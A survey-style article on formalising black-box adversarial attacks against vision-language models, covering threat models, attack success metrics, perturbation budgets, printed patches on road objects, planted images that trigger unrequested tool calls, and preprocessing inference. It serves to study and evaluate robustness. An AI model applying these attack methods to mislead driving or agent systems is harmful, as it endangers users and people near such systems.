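# Black-box adversarial attacks on vision-language models: how the attack is formalised and what the attacker is assumed to know

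## Vision-language models, adversarial inputs and the parts of a threat model

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text. The large multimodal assistants now on sale are VLMs, and some robots run on similar models that output movements instead of text. An adversarial attack on a VLM is a deliberate change to its input that makes it give a wrong answer or one the attacker wants. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's parameters (the numbers learned in training) or its gradients (how fast the output changes as each pixel changes).

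Researchers who publish adversarial attacks on vision-language models usually state in a few lines what the attacker wants, is allowed to change and can observe. Readers need these lines to interpret the reported numbers, and they need some knowledge of how an image is fed into a language model to understand them.

### How an image reaches the language model

Most VLMs have three parts. A vision encoder divides the image into a grid of square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that describes its content. A projector, usually a small network, maps these vectors into the space in which the language model represents pieces of text, called tokens. The language model takes the mapped vectors, or visual tokens, together with the text tokens and produces the answer one token at a time. *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models*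 (2026) writes the encoder's output for an image $I$ as $N$ vectors, $X = \mathcal{E}_v(I)$, and the projector's output as $Z = \mathcal{P}(X)$.

LLaVA-1.5, an open model that attack researchers often use as a victim, resizes every image to 336 × 336 pixels. Its encoder produces a 24 × 24 grid of vectors, one for each patch of 14 × 14 pixels, so the language model receives 576 visual tokens. InternVL3.5 takes 448 × 448 pixels but merges each 2 × 2 block of vectors into one, which leaves 256 tokens, according to the model details in *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). Everything the image contributes to the reply passes through these few hundred vectors, so an attacker who can change them can change the reply without altering the text.

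Generation has two stages, which *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls prefill and decode. In prefill, the language model processes the whole input. In decode, it computes a probability for every possible next token at each step, and a decoding rule picks one. Greedy decoding and beam search, which *Hawkeye* (2026) describes, return the same reply each time. Many deployed systems instead choose the token at random according to the probabilities, so the same image and question can produce different replies, which matters when counting successful attacks.

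The visual parts of a VLM can be tiny compared with the language model. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) reports an experiment in which training only a 50-million-parameter projector was enough to connect a 400-million-parameter encoder to a 743-billion-parameter language model. The encoder and projector together hold about 0.06 per cent of that system's parameters. Most current VLMs are instead built by training the encoder and language model jointly, after which the encoder no longer matches the copy it started from.

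The victim $f$ is the whole model under attack. It takes an image $x$ and a text prompt $t$ and returns a reply $y = f(x,t)$. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the image, so the victim receives $x + \delta$. If the victim samples its replies, $y$ is a random draw.

### Adversarial examples and the two classical objectives

Adversarial inputs are older than deep learning. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks, traces them to theoretical work from 1988 and to studies from 2004 that defeated linear spam filters. The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who took photographs that the image classifier AlexNet labelled correctly and searched for tiny changes that would make it err. In their published samples, the network labels every altered picture an ostrich. The average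 distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

An adversarial example is an input $x + \delta$ that the model gets wrong, even though it is so close to an ordinary input $x$ that the right answer stays the same. The literature has two standard ways to define "close" and "wrong" formally.

Szegedy and colleagues asked for the smallest change that produces a chosen error. For a classifier $f$, which takes no prompt, and a wrong label $l$, the problem is

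$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) = l, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^m .$$

The last condition keeps the result a valid image of $m$ pixel values. The exact problem is hard, so they instead minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the classifier's loss on label $l$ (which falls as the classifier gets closer to predicting that label). *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) keeps this form and allows other distances: $L_0$ counts the pixel values that change, $L_2$ is Euclidean length, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value.

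The other objective fixes the size of the change and asks how much damage fits inside it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(f(x+\delta), y_{\text{true}}),$$

where $L$ measures how far the output is from the correct answer and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted perturbations, commonly all $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$. With gradients in hand there is a cheap approximation, the fast gradient sign method: move every pixel value by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and pulls the image back into $\mathcal{S}$ after each. A standard illustration, which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reprints, uses the one-step method with $\varepsilon = 0.007$;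 the classifier then reports "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence.

The minimum-norm problem yields a distance for each image, and the maximum-loss problem yields the share of images that fail at a given $\varepsilon$. If both use the same distance and the same definition of error, an image fails at $\varepsilon$ exactly when its minimum distance is no more than $\varepsilon$, so the failure shares at every $\varepsilon$ provide the same information as the minimum distances. This holds for exact solutions, but real attacks find approximate ones, and a failed attack is weak evidence that no successful perturbation exists. Mądry and colleagues restarted projected gradient descent from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses were tightly bunched, which suggests that methods of this kind rarely miss a much better solution. Their result applies to attackers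 who have gradients and provides little evidence about those who lack them.

Both surveys closest to the present subject carry the maximum-loss form over to VLMs. Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Manipulation Meets Attack Goals*, and Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, separate an untargeted attack, where any wrong reply will do, from a targeted one, where the attacker wants a particular reply. With an unchanged prompt the two problems are

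$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(f(x+\delta,t), y_{\text{true}}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(f(x+\delta,t), y_{\text{target}}).$$

Dai and colleagues also let the attacker perturb the text, within a budget of its own.

### White-box, grey-box and black-box access

These formulas don't specify what access the attacker has to the victim model. A white-box attacker has full access to the model's internals and can use its gradients. A black-box attacker has no access to the internals, and a grey-box attacker has partial access, for instance to the architecture but not the parameters. NIST justifies white-box tests as a check against the worst case and calls black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interface that ordinary users have.

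The terms white-box, grey-box and black-box are not fully settled. Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems*, recognise only white-box and black-box attacks and put the black-box attacker in the position of an end user, so their scheme has no category for partial knowledge. Jain and colleagues use all three classes and count 36 black-box works among the 65 they tabulate, against 16 white-box, 4 grey-box and 9 that mix levels. They also list one work, a 2023 study by Zhao and colleagues, under both grey-box and black-box. Readers can therefore learn rather little from the label alone, which is why finer divisions of attacker knowledge exist.

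An attacker without access to the victim model's gradients can use two kinds of attack. In a transfer attack, the attacker creates the altered image using a surrogate, a different model to which they have full access, and then inputs the image to the victim model. In a query-based attack, the attacker sends inputs to the victim model and uses its outputs to improve the next input.

Szegedy and colleagues had already reported in their 2013 paper that adversarial examples can transfer between models. They trained several small networks on handwritten digits, made adversarial examples for each, and tested them on the others. Examples built for one two-layer network caused 20.3 per cent errors in a smaller one, while random noise of greater average size caused none. The effect is real, but most of those examples did not transfer, and the error rates ranged from 2 to 87 per cent depending on the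 pair of models and the size of the distortion. Query-based methods for image classifiers followed. NIST mentions zeroth-order optimisation, which estimates gradients from the victim model's confidence scores, and the Boundary Attack, which needs only the final label.

The boundary between the two families is unclear when the attacker trains a surrogate on the victim's answers to queries, as Papernot and colleagues did. NIST classifies this work under transfer attacks. However, any comparison of query counts should define a transfer attack as one built without feedback from the victim, and that definition excludes this method.

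### What changes when the victim is a VLM

An image classifier has a fixed list of labels, so a program can check whether $f(x+\delta)$ equals $l$. A VLM replies in free text. "A dog asleep on a sofa" and "a tired puppy indoors" may both describe the same photograph correctly, and a reply can be half wrong, evasive or empty. In practice, a human rater, a rule that looks for certain words, or another language model decides which replies count as errors, so the attack's measured success depends on this judge as well as on the victim. If the victim samples its replies, the same $x+\delta$ may also succeed on one try and fail on the next, so success becomes a probability.

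The prompt is a further complication, because it may belong to someone else. A user who tries to get past a chatbot's safeguards writes $t$ and supplies $x$. A person who plants an altered picture on a web page controls only the picture, and a stranger's question arrives with it later. Jain and colleagues describe work by Fu and colleagues in which an altered image led a model to call tools, such as calendar management, that the user's innocuous text had not requested. They also describe images that keep their effect when the attacker does not know the question at all. One natural way to write this case replaces the single prompt by a distribution $\mathcal{T}$ of plausible ones:

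$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}} \, L(f(x+\delta,t), y_{\text{target}}).$$

Planting an image without knowing which prompt will accompany it is a harder attack than fooling the model on one known question. A success rate measured with the prompt known in advance therefore does not estimate how often a planted image would work.

A victim model may use parts built by other developers. CLIP, a publicly available model that learned to match images with captions, and others like it "have become standard visual backbones" for later multimodal models, according to *MS-Resampler* (2026). In Dai and colleagues' list of common victims, BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 share one type of encoder, and LLaVA and Otter share another. The encoders of GPT-4V and Google Gemini are listed as undisclosed. Newer models also reuse existing encoders. *Youtu-VL* (2026) bases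 its encoder on the public SigLIP-2, and *VisionPangu* (2026) takes its encoder from InternVL3-2B and trains it further.

An attacker who knows this can download a close relative of the victim's encoder and compute gradients on it, even if the rest of the system is secret. An attacker may also choose the right encoder by luck. Jain and colleagues summarise a 2023 attack in which Dong and colleagues optimised images against open encoders and caused Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, to describe them wrongly. Whether such an attack is black-box depends on what the attacker knew about the victim's components, and describing the victim only as "a commercial product" doesn't specify that. This ambiguity may partly explain the low count of grey-box works in the survey.

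### The five entries, and what a success rate measures

A threat model is the statement that settles these questions before the experiment starts. It has five entries.

| Entry | What the evaluator writes down | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Which replies $y$ count as success, over which images and prompts | Any wrong caption; one chosen sentence |
| Permitted changes | What the attacker may alter, and how far | $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$ with $t$ unchanged |
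| Prior knowledge | What the attacker holds before the first query | A surrogate; the victim's public encoder |
| Feedback | What a query returns to the attacker | Scores, text, a label, an executed action, nothing |
| Budget | How many queries the attacker may send | One; a thousand |

The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is part of the permitted changes, while the "budget" entry in the threat model refers to the number of queries. For attacks that proceed step by step, the same entries can also be expressed mathematically as a decision process.

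Evaluations usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that meet the success test. Changing any part of the threat model can change the ASR, even if the victim model stays the same. A robustness figure therefore applies only to the threat model under which it was measured. For example, Mądry and colleagues reported that one of their networks, trained to resist attack on the CIFAR10 set of small photographs, kept 46 per cent accuracy against a white-box attacker and 64 per cent against transfer attacks.

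The number of tries can matter even more. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a published comparison of two methods for getting the language model Llama 2 13B Chat to comply with harmful requests. For the method with a reported success rate of 0.89, the experimenters had drawn 392 replies to each request and scored the most promising one. For the method with a rate of 0.31, they had drawn a single reply. If one reply succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ independent replies succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$, which is 0.98 when $p = 0.01$ and $K = 392$. The study covered only text, but the same arithmetic holds for any model that samples its replies. In their own test on the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, the researchers sent harmful requests with no attack applied, sampled 50 replies to each at a high-randomness setting,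 and obtained a success rate of 0.83.

The success test can also distort a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right on 80 per cent of replies from each. The measured success rates are nevertheless 60 and 46 per cent, because the judge mistakes failed attacks for successes more often with one system than with the other.

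To fix this, they propose a probabilistic threat model with three components: the success criteria, the distribution of goals, and the conditions under which the attacker works. The first two make up the goal entry in the table, and the third covers the other four entries. They add that authors often define ASR ambiguously and release code that does not compute it. Readers usually cannot correct the comparison afterwards unless the experimenters logged their attempts in fine detail.

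## Stating the goal, the success test and the permitted changes

To compute a success rate, the evaluator must classify each attempt as a success or a failure. The maximum-loss objective isn't enough for this, because an attacker can raise the loss on the correct answer substantially while the model still gives that answer. For free text, the loss is also computed on only one of many acceptable wordings. The evaluator therefore also needs a success test $s$, a rule that takes a reply with its image and prompt and returns 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed.

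### From a goal to a set of replies

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, write the goal as a set. They call $\mathcal{R}^+$ the replies that fit the facts of the scene and comply with human rules, and $\mathcal{R}^-$ the replies that contradict the facts or break the rules. The attacker wants a perturbation with

$$f(x+\delta,t) \in \mathcal{R}^- \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon .$$

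The goal is untargeted, and the attack succeeds if the reply is any member of $\mathcal{R}^-$. Deciding which replies belong in that set is hard. The paper's example is a sharp turn, which may be the best action when a pedestrian steps into the lane but is usually unsafe otherwise. The set therefore depends on the scene and the question, so $\mathcal{R}^-(x,t)$ would be more careful notation. An evaluator also has to place replies that fit neither description. For example, "I cannot help with this image" contradicts no fact and breaks no traffic rule, but it gives the car no instruction.

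In their experiments, Wang and colleagues use a looser criterion, under which an attack succeeds if the reply's evaluation score decreases or the vehicle starts to behave in an accident-prone way. Whether an attack succeeds can therefore depend heavily on which score is used. On questions from DriveLM, a driving benchmark, their attack cut the benchmark's match score from 38.31 to 19.58 but left accuracy unchanged at 70.00, so a test of accuracy alone would have found no effect.

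A targeted goal replaces $\mathcal{R}^-$ with a much smaller set, the replies that mean what the attacker wants. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, tested both goals on the same four open VLMs, with full access to the vision encoder. For the untargeted goal, the description of the altered image had to differ in meaning from the description of the original. For the targeted goal, it had to match a second image, picked at random. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, untargeted success rates ranged from 93.0 to 99.8 per cent across the models, and targeted rates from 2.0 to 41.2 per cent. Phi-3.5-Vision had the lowest rate for each goal, so whether it looks nearly defenceless or nearly immune depends on the goal. Random pairing makes the targeted task unusually hard because the two images may be unrelated, and an attacker who chose a target close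 to the original would probably do better.

Between these two lies a goal that concerns one object. *ADVEDM* (2025) deals with VLMs that make decisions for vehicles and robot arms, and treats a reply as a list of statements $d_1, \dots, d_n$, one for each object in the image. The attacker wants to change the statement about object $k$ and leave the others alone. With $d'_i$ for the statements after the attack and $\tau$ for a similarity threshold, the problem is

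$$\min_{\delta} \; \mathrm{sim}(d'_k, d_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{sim}(d'_i, d_i) > \tau \;\; (i \ne k), \quad \|\delta\|_2 < \varepsilon .$$

The constraint exists because a driving model that suddenly detects a kitchen reports an error, and the car does nothing the attacker wanted. If the model instead detects the same road without the truck, it issues a valid but wrong instruction. The paper has one attack that removes an object and another that adds one. The formula fits removal better because, for addition, the clean reply contains no statement about the absent object, so the evaluator has to specify the new statement directly.

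*ADVEDM*, however, leaves the constraint on other objects out of its success test for ordinary image descriptions. An attack succeeds if the target object disappears from the description (or appears in it), and a separate preservation rate records how many of the other objects survive. Three older attacks, which disturb the whole image, score 74 to 85 per cent on this test but preserve only 11 to 19 per cent of the other objects. The removal attack scores 76.8 per cent and preserves 66.7 per cent. The formal goal requires both conditions to hold on the same image, and the two averages don't show how often that happened.

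The preservation rate also cannot reach 1 when the attack removes its target, because it divides the number of original objects that remain by the total number of original objects, including the target. An attack that removes only the target from a description of three objects therefore scores two thirds.

Other goals require the same image to meet two conditions. *Still There, No Longer Seen* (2026) concerns models that discard or merge some of their visual tokens to save computation. Its ideal attack leaves the answer correct when the model uses all its tokens and makes it wrong when the model uses the reduced set. An image that fools the model in both cases doesn't meet this goal, although it would count as a success in nearly every other evaluation. Dai and colleagues have a class of "exploitation" attacks that aim to make the model more expensive to run. The content of the reply matters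 less for these attacks, and a test for them would measure computation or the length of the reply.

### Tests for free text

The simplest test compares the reply with an exact answer. *Steal the Patch Size* (Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) showed models a grid of coloured squares and asked for the number of cells along a side. A program extracted an integer from the reply and compared it with the true number. Nobody has to interpret the reply, but the method works only for questions with one short answer, and the evaluator must decide in advance what to do when the program finds no integer.

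Benchmarks with longer answers often come with a scoring function, and an evaluator can count an attack as successful when the score falls to zero. Under this demanding rule, an attack that lowers a caption's score from 0.8 to 0.1 fails, though it would succeed if any decrease counted. Neither rule is wrong, but success rates measured under the two rules aren't comparable.

A third method turns two replies into vectors with a text encoder and measures the cosine of the angle between them. A targeted attack succeeds if the similarity to the target reply exceeds a threshold, and an untargeted attack succeeds if the similarity to the correct reply falls below a threshold. The untargeted test can favour a weaker attack. *ADVEDM* reports average similarities without applying a threshold, but its results on the Dolphins driving benchmark illustrate the problem. Its removal attack produced the intended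 wrong decision in 74.5 per cent of cases, and the replies had an average similarity of 0.501 to the clean ones. An older attack, MF-ii, produced it in 14.8 per cent of cases with an average similarity of 0.258, so a test based on low similarity would have ranked MF-ii higher. Valid wrong decisions share their structure with valid right ones ("The vehicle should go straight", "The vehicle should turn left"), so their vectors lie close together, while those of useless replies lie far away.

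Keyword matching checks whether the victim's output contains particular words. Hu and colleagues use a similar test in their attack experiments, counting an attempt as successful if the victim outputs the name of the target class. The method takes little compute and anyone can repeat it, but it mishandles denials and synonyms. A search for "truck" matches "there is no truck ahead" and misses "a lorry is blocking the lane".

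Many evaluators now use a second language model, the judge, to decide whether an attack succeeded. Zini and colleagues asked each victim for a one-sentence description and had a small model, Granite-4.0-micro, decide whether two descriptions had the same content. *ADVEDM* uses GPT-3.5-turbo and other language models to extract the objects from a reply. A judge can handle paraphrase, which the other methods do badly. But a judge that receives only two texts cannot check them against the picture. If the victim first describes a photograph as "a dog asleep" and then as "a living room with a grey sofa", both may be accurate, and the judge may still find that the content differs. A simple control is to have the victim describe each clean image twice and the judge compare the two descriptions. The share of pairs judged different is the success rate that the test would give without any attack.

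### One reply under several tests

The appendix to *ADVEDM* gives examples of a model's replies to a road image before and after attack. On the clean image, the model reports a green light, a truck ahead in its lane and cars in the lane to the left, and decides to go straight while keeping a safe speed and distance. After one of the older attacks, it describes a plate of fruit on a table with a cat nearby and replies that it can make no relevant decision. After the removal attack, it reports a green light and no vehicles or pedestrians ahead, and decides that it can accelerate safely.

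Suppose the attacker wanted the truck to disappear. The table shows the results of six tests on the two altered replies, where "yes" means the attack counts as a success.

| Success test | "Plate of fruit" reply | "Accelerate" reply |
|---|---|---|
| The decision differs from the clean one | Yes | Yes |
| The word "truck" is absent | Yes | Yes |
| The words "truck" and "vehicle" are both absent | Yes | No |
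| The reply still reports the green light | No | Yes |
| The reply contains a valid driving decision | No | Yes |
| The truck is gone and the decision is valid and wrong | No | Yes |

The fruit reply passes the first three tests and fails the rest. The slightly longer word list in the third row reverses the result for the more dangerous reply, because that reply mentions vehicles to say there are none.

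The same thing happens on a larger scale. Against the model Otter, MF-ii succeeded on 87.3 per cent of ordinary photographs, where the object only had to vanish from the description. It succeeded on 8 per cent of road scenes from the Dolphins benchmark, where the model had to make the wrong decision that would follow if the object were absent. The images and prompts also changed, so the difference in tests can't explain the whole gap, but it probably explains most of it, since the paper attributes the older attacks' failures to invalid replies.

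### Inputs that fail without an attack

Models make mistakes on unaltered images too, so an evaluator who counts every wrong reply to an altered image as a success gives the attacker credit for those mistakes. With a clean accuracy of 70 per cent, as in the DriveLM experiment, an attack that leaves the image unchanged would score 30 per cent.

The remedy is to count only inputs on which the test returned 0 before the attack:

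$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\#\{i : s(f(x_i,t_i)) = 0 \ \text{and}\ s(f(x_i+\delta_i,t_i)) = 1\}}{\#\{i : s(f(x_i,t_i)) = 0\}} .$$

For a targeted goal, the same formula excludes images for which the model already gives the target reply. Comparing accuracy before and after the attack is a poor substitute, because accuracy can stay at 70 per cent if the attack had no effect or if it made ten correct answers wrong and accidentally made ten wrong answers correct.

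The road tests by Wang and colleagues show the size of the problem in a small sample. They drove two robotic vehicles along three routes each, covering every route three times without adversarial patches and three times with them. Failures rose from 5 of 18 runs without patches to 16 of 18 with them. The researchers correctly report this as a fall in completed runs from 72.2 to 11.1 per cent. It would be a mistake to read the 16 failures as an attack success rate of 89 per cent, because some of those runs might have failed without patches. In two of the six combinations of vehicle and route, all three clean runs succeeded, but only one of the six runs with patches did. The effect therefore remains when the other four combinations are excluded, though six runs are very few.

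A single clean check is not enough if the victim samples its replies. Each input then has two probabilities of passing the success test, $q_i$ without the attack and $p_i$ with it:

$$q_i = \Pr[s(f(x_i,t_i)) = 1], \qquad p_i = \Pr[s(f(x_i+\delta_i,t_i)) = 1].$$

An image with $q_i = 0.2$ passes a single clean check four times in five. It then produces an apparent success one time in five, even if $\delta_i$ is zero. It would still pass five clean checks in a row about a third of the time. It is safer to sample both conditions repeatedly and report the average of $q_i$ beside the average of $p_i$.

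Hu and colleagues found that closed commercial models can vary their answers even at temperature 0, which should make a model pick its most probable token every time. They used 200 images for every grid setting and repeated the experiments six times.

### Pixel budgets

The permitted changes also form a set, the $\mathcal{S}$ of the maximum-loss problem. To interpret a pixel budget $\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$, a reader needs to know the norm $p$, the size $\varepsilon$, the pixel scale and the number of values $m$.

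A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has $m = 3 \times 224 \times 224 = 150{,}528$ values. A common budget is $\varepsilon = 8/255$ in the $L_\infty$ norm, so each value may move by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps, or about 0.031 on a scale of 0 to 1. If every value moves by the full amount, the Euclidean length of the change is

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \varepsilon\sqrt{m} = \frac{8}{255} \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.0314 \times 388.0 \approx 12.2 .$$

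An attacker who instead had a Euclidean budget of 12.2, the maximum length under the $L_\infty$ budget, could make all of these changes and many others. For example, the attacker could turn a square of 7 × 7 pixels from black to white, which the $L_\infty$ budget forbids. This changes 147 values by 1 each, so the change has Euclidean length $\sqrt{147} \approx 12.1$.

The maximum Euclidean length also depends on resolution. The same 8 steps per value allow a length of about 18.3 at 336 × 336 pixels and about 55.6 at 1024 × 1024. A fixed Euclidean budget therefore allows less change per pixel, on average, as the image grows, while an $L_\infty$ budget sets the same per-pixel limit at any resolution.

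Papers do not always give all of this. *ADVEDM* writes its constraint with the Euclidean norm, then sets $\varepsilon$ to 8/255 in the experiments without naming a norm. Under the Euclidean norm, with pixel values on a 0-to-1 scale, the attacker could change only 64 values in the whole picture by one brightness step each. The intended limit is almost certainly up to 8 brightness steps for every value.

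The budgets also vary a lot. Hu and colleagues use 8/255, Zini and colleagues go from 0.05 up to 0.20 (51 brightness steps), and Wang and colleagues use 0.1 in the $L_\infty$ norm. If all of them measure on the 0-to-1 scale, Wang and colleagues' budget is about three times that of Hu and colleagues. A larger budget never hurts an attacker whose goal is any wrong reply, because it still permits every change the smaller budget allowed. In practice it can hurt an attack with an object-level goal. In *ADVEDM*, the preservation rate dropped sharply from 12/255 upwards, as the perturbation began to damage the objects it was supposed to preserve.

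### Patches, text edits and joint changes

A patch attack changes a small region as much as it likes and leaves the rest of the image alone. With a mask $M$ that is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, and patch content $r$, the victim receives

$$x' = (1-M)\odot x + M \odot r ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The budget here is the area of $M$ and the places where the attacker may put it. Wang and colleagues gave their patches 12 per cent of the image size and no limit on pixel change, printed them, and attached them to a stop sign and to an obstacle vehicle. If the 12 per cent refers to area, a patch in a 224 × 224 image covers about 18,000 values and can have a Euclidean length of 134, eleven times the figure for the 8/255 budget. A person would see such a patch immediately. The claim behind a patch attack is that nobody would find a sticker on a sign suspicious, and a norm can't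 express that.

A printed patch also changes size in the camera image as the vehicle approaches, so the threat model should specify the viewing distances and angles. For video, it should also specify how often the attacker may intervene. Wang and colleagues attacked the camera images every 50 frames in their simulator tests.

Text needs a different kind of limit, because you can't subtract one sentence from another until you choose how to represent sentences as numbers. The meaning of Dai and colleagues' text budget, $\|\delta_{\text{txt}}\|_p \le \varepsilon_{\text{txt}}$, therefore depends on that choice. A more concrete limit is an edit distance $d$, such as the number of changed characters, words or tokens, which permits the prompts $\{t' : d(t,t') \le k\}$.

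A small edit can change the correct answer. If the attacker replaces "left" with "right" in "What is on the left of the road?", a model that answers the new question correctly will be marked wrong against the old reference answer. The evaluator therefore has to allow only edits that keep $y_{\text{true}}$ valid, and someone has to check that the edits do so.

If the attacker may change both inputs, the permitted set contains every pair of an allowed image change and an allowed prompt. Since leaving one input alone is always allowed, the best joint attack is at least as strong as the best attack on the image only. A joint attack's higher success rate may therefore come only from the larger set. Written words inside a picture, which Dai and colleagues call typography, are hard to classify because they are part of the image but work through their meaning. They usually exceed any small pixel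 budget, so the permitted set needs to list them separately.

### Who controls the prompt

In the driving and robot attacks, the system's operator writes the prompt. *ADVEDM* perturbs only the image for this reason, since system prompts are fixed in advance and hard to reach from outside. Wang and colleagues also leave the instruction unchanged. *Still There, No Longer Seen* also denies the attacker access to the question, the reference answer and the language model while the perturbation is being constructed. The choice of prompt also affects what is measured. Zini and colleagues always request a one-sentence description, so their rates apply to that request. The same image might well fail to mislead the model when the prompt is a narrow question about one detail.

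### Changes before and after preprocessing

Systems rarely pass an uploaded image to the model as it is. They resize it, crop it, compress it or round its values. If $\pi$ stands for all these steps, an evaluator can place the perturbation on either side of them:

$$y = f(\pi(x+\delta),\,t) \qquad \text{or} \qquad y = f(\pi(x)+\delta,\,t).$$

The first form describes someone who uploads a file or puts an object in front of a camera. The second describes someone who has already broken into the system and can alter the image on its way to the model, which Wang and colleagues list as one possible route. Researchers often use the second form because it is convenient, without assuming such an intruder. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) found that earlier tests on image classifiers had often fed adversarial images straight into the victim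 model or only resized them first. When the researchers restored each victim's usual resizing and cropping, the attacks became less effective.

The most careful measurements of what this costs an uninformed attacker come from Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*. Their victim is an image classifier that returns only a label, and they measure how large a Euclidean change an attack needs in the image as uploaded. Without preprocessing, a query-based method called HopSkipJump needed an average change of 3.6. When the system shrank images from 1024 × 1024 to 224 × 224 pixels by bilinear interpolation, which averages neighbouring pixels, the same method needed 25.5. (Their introduction gives the slightly different figures 3.7 and 28.5.)

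That is a sevenfold increase, but part of it comes from measuring the change by its total length. The larger image has about 21 times as many values, so a change of equal strength per value is about 4.6 times as long. A fairer comparison is with an attacker who faces the same resizing and knows about it. This attacker needed 6.0, so not knowing about the resizing made the required change about four times as large. For JPEG compression at quality 60, the figures were 9.2 without the knowledge and 1.5 with it. For a crop from 256 to 224 pixels, they were 4.2 without it and 3.6 or 3.7 with it, depending on the method.

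Preprocessing maps many different uploads to the same processed image, so an attacker who tries small variations of an upload to learn how the victim responds will often send variations that $\pi$ erases, and will learn nothing from them. Changes to pixels that the system crops away also waste the perturbation budget. More queries didn't solve the problem in the cases that Sitawarin and colleagues plotted, where progress levelled off after about 10,000 queries and the uninformed attack never caught up with the informed one. Finding out what $\pi$ does took far fewer queries, about 50 when the resizing came from a short list of common settings and 632 on average when it could be any size from 200 to 800 pixels.

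Preprocessing that the attacker did not anticipate can also look like a defence. *MissClick* (2026) attacks models that receive a screenshot and an instruction and return the position where a computer agent should click. JPEG compression at quality 75, or a mild blur, cut the untargeted success rate against the model OS-Atlas from 75.1 per cent to below 21 per cent. *MissClick* warns that this result does not apply to an attacker who optimises the image with the compression included. Compression also lowered the model's clean accuracy from 84.2 to 79.3 per cent, so for each version of $\pi$ evaluators need a new list of the images that the model handles correctly.

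Hu and colleagues inferred the hidden preprocessing of commercial VLMs from text replies alone. They concluded that GPT-4o, in its low-detail setting, resizes every image to 512 × 512 pixels and that Claude 3.7 works at varying resolutions. Their method gave the right answer for open Qwen models, whose settings are public. They then ran a targeted transfer attack at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ on 1,000 images. With generic preprocessing, it succeeded on 78.5 per cent of images against GPT-4o and 13.5 per cent against Claude 3.7. When they tailored the attack to each model's preprocessing, the success rates rose to 86.5 and 18.5 per cent.

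These gains are much smaller than the effect on the classifier. The experiment also doesn't isolate the value of knowing $\pi$, because the informed versions used a different objective, which rewarded images that fooled one model but not the other. The full measurement of $\pi$ took about 48,000 queries for one configuration. A smaller one that already showed the pattern would take about 8,000 and cost 10 to 50 dollars. An evaluator should list $\pi$ under prior knowledge if the attacker is given it, and add those queries to the budget if the attacker has to discover it.

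## What the attacker knows before the first query

An attacker may know many facts in advance, such as how the victim preprocesses its inputs. Researchers have recorded these facts as a tuple, as a set, and as positions on several axes. All three formats treat the victim as a single model, which doesn't fit a VLM very well.

### A tuple, a set and four axes

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, describe an attacker's knowledge of a classifier by four components,

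$$\theta = (\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, f, w).$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data, $\mathcal{X}$ the features that the classifier reads, $f$ the learning algorithm with the objective it minimises, and $w$ the trained parameters. A white-box attacker has all four. An attacker who lacks a component replaces it with an estimate, which Biggio and Roli mark with a hat. An attacker who knows the features and the type of model, but has to collect similar data and train a copy, has $(\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \mathcal{X}, f, \hat{w})$. If the type of model is also unknown, the tuple becomes $(\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \mathcal{X}, \hat{f}, \hat{w})$. Biggio and Roli call both attackers grey-box, and in their black-box case every component has a hat. The tuple has no entry for queries, so two attackers with the same tuple can differ in how many queries they may send to the victim model.

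Ye, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models*, use a set instead. With $A$ for the architecture and $w$ again for the parameters, their white-box, grey-box and black-box attackers hold

$$\mathcal{K}_W = \{x, y, w, A, \nabla_w L\}, \qquad \mathcal{K}_G = \{x, y, A\}, \qquad \mathcal{K}_B = \{(x, f(x))\}.$$

The gradient $\nabla_w L$ adds little, since an attacker with the parameters and the architecture can compute it. None of the three sets includes training data. All three include the victim's replies, so they mix prior knowledge with feedback. An attacker who builds an image on surrogate models and sends it to the victim once has less than $\mathcal{K}_B$ while building the image, because it has not yet seen any replies.

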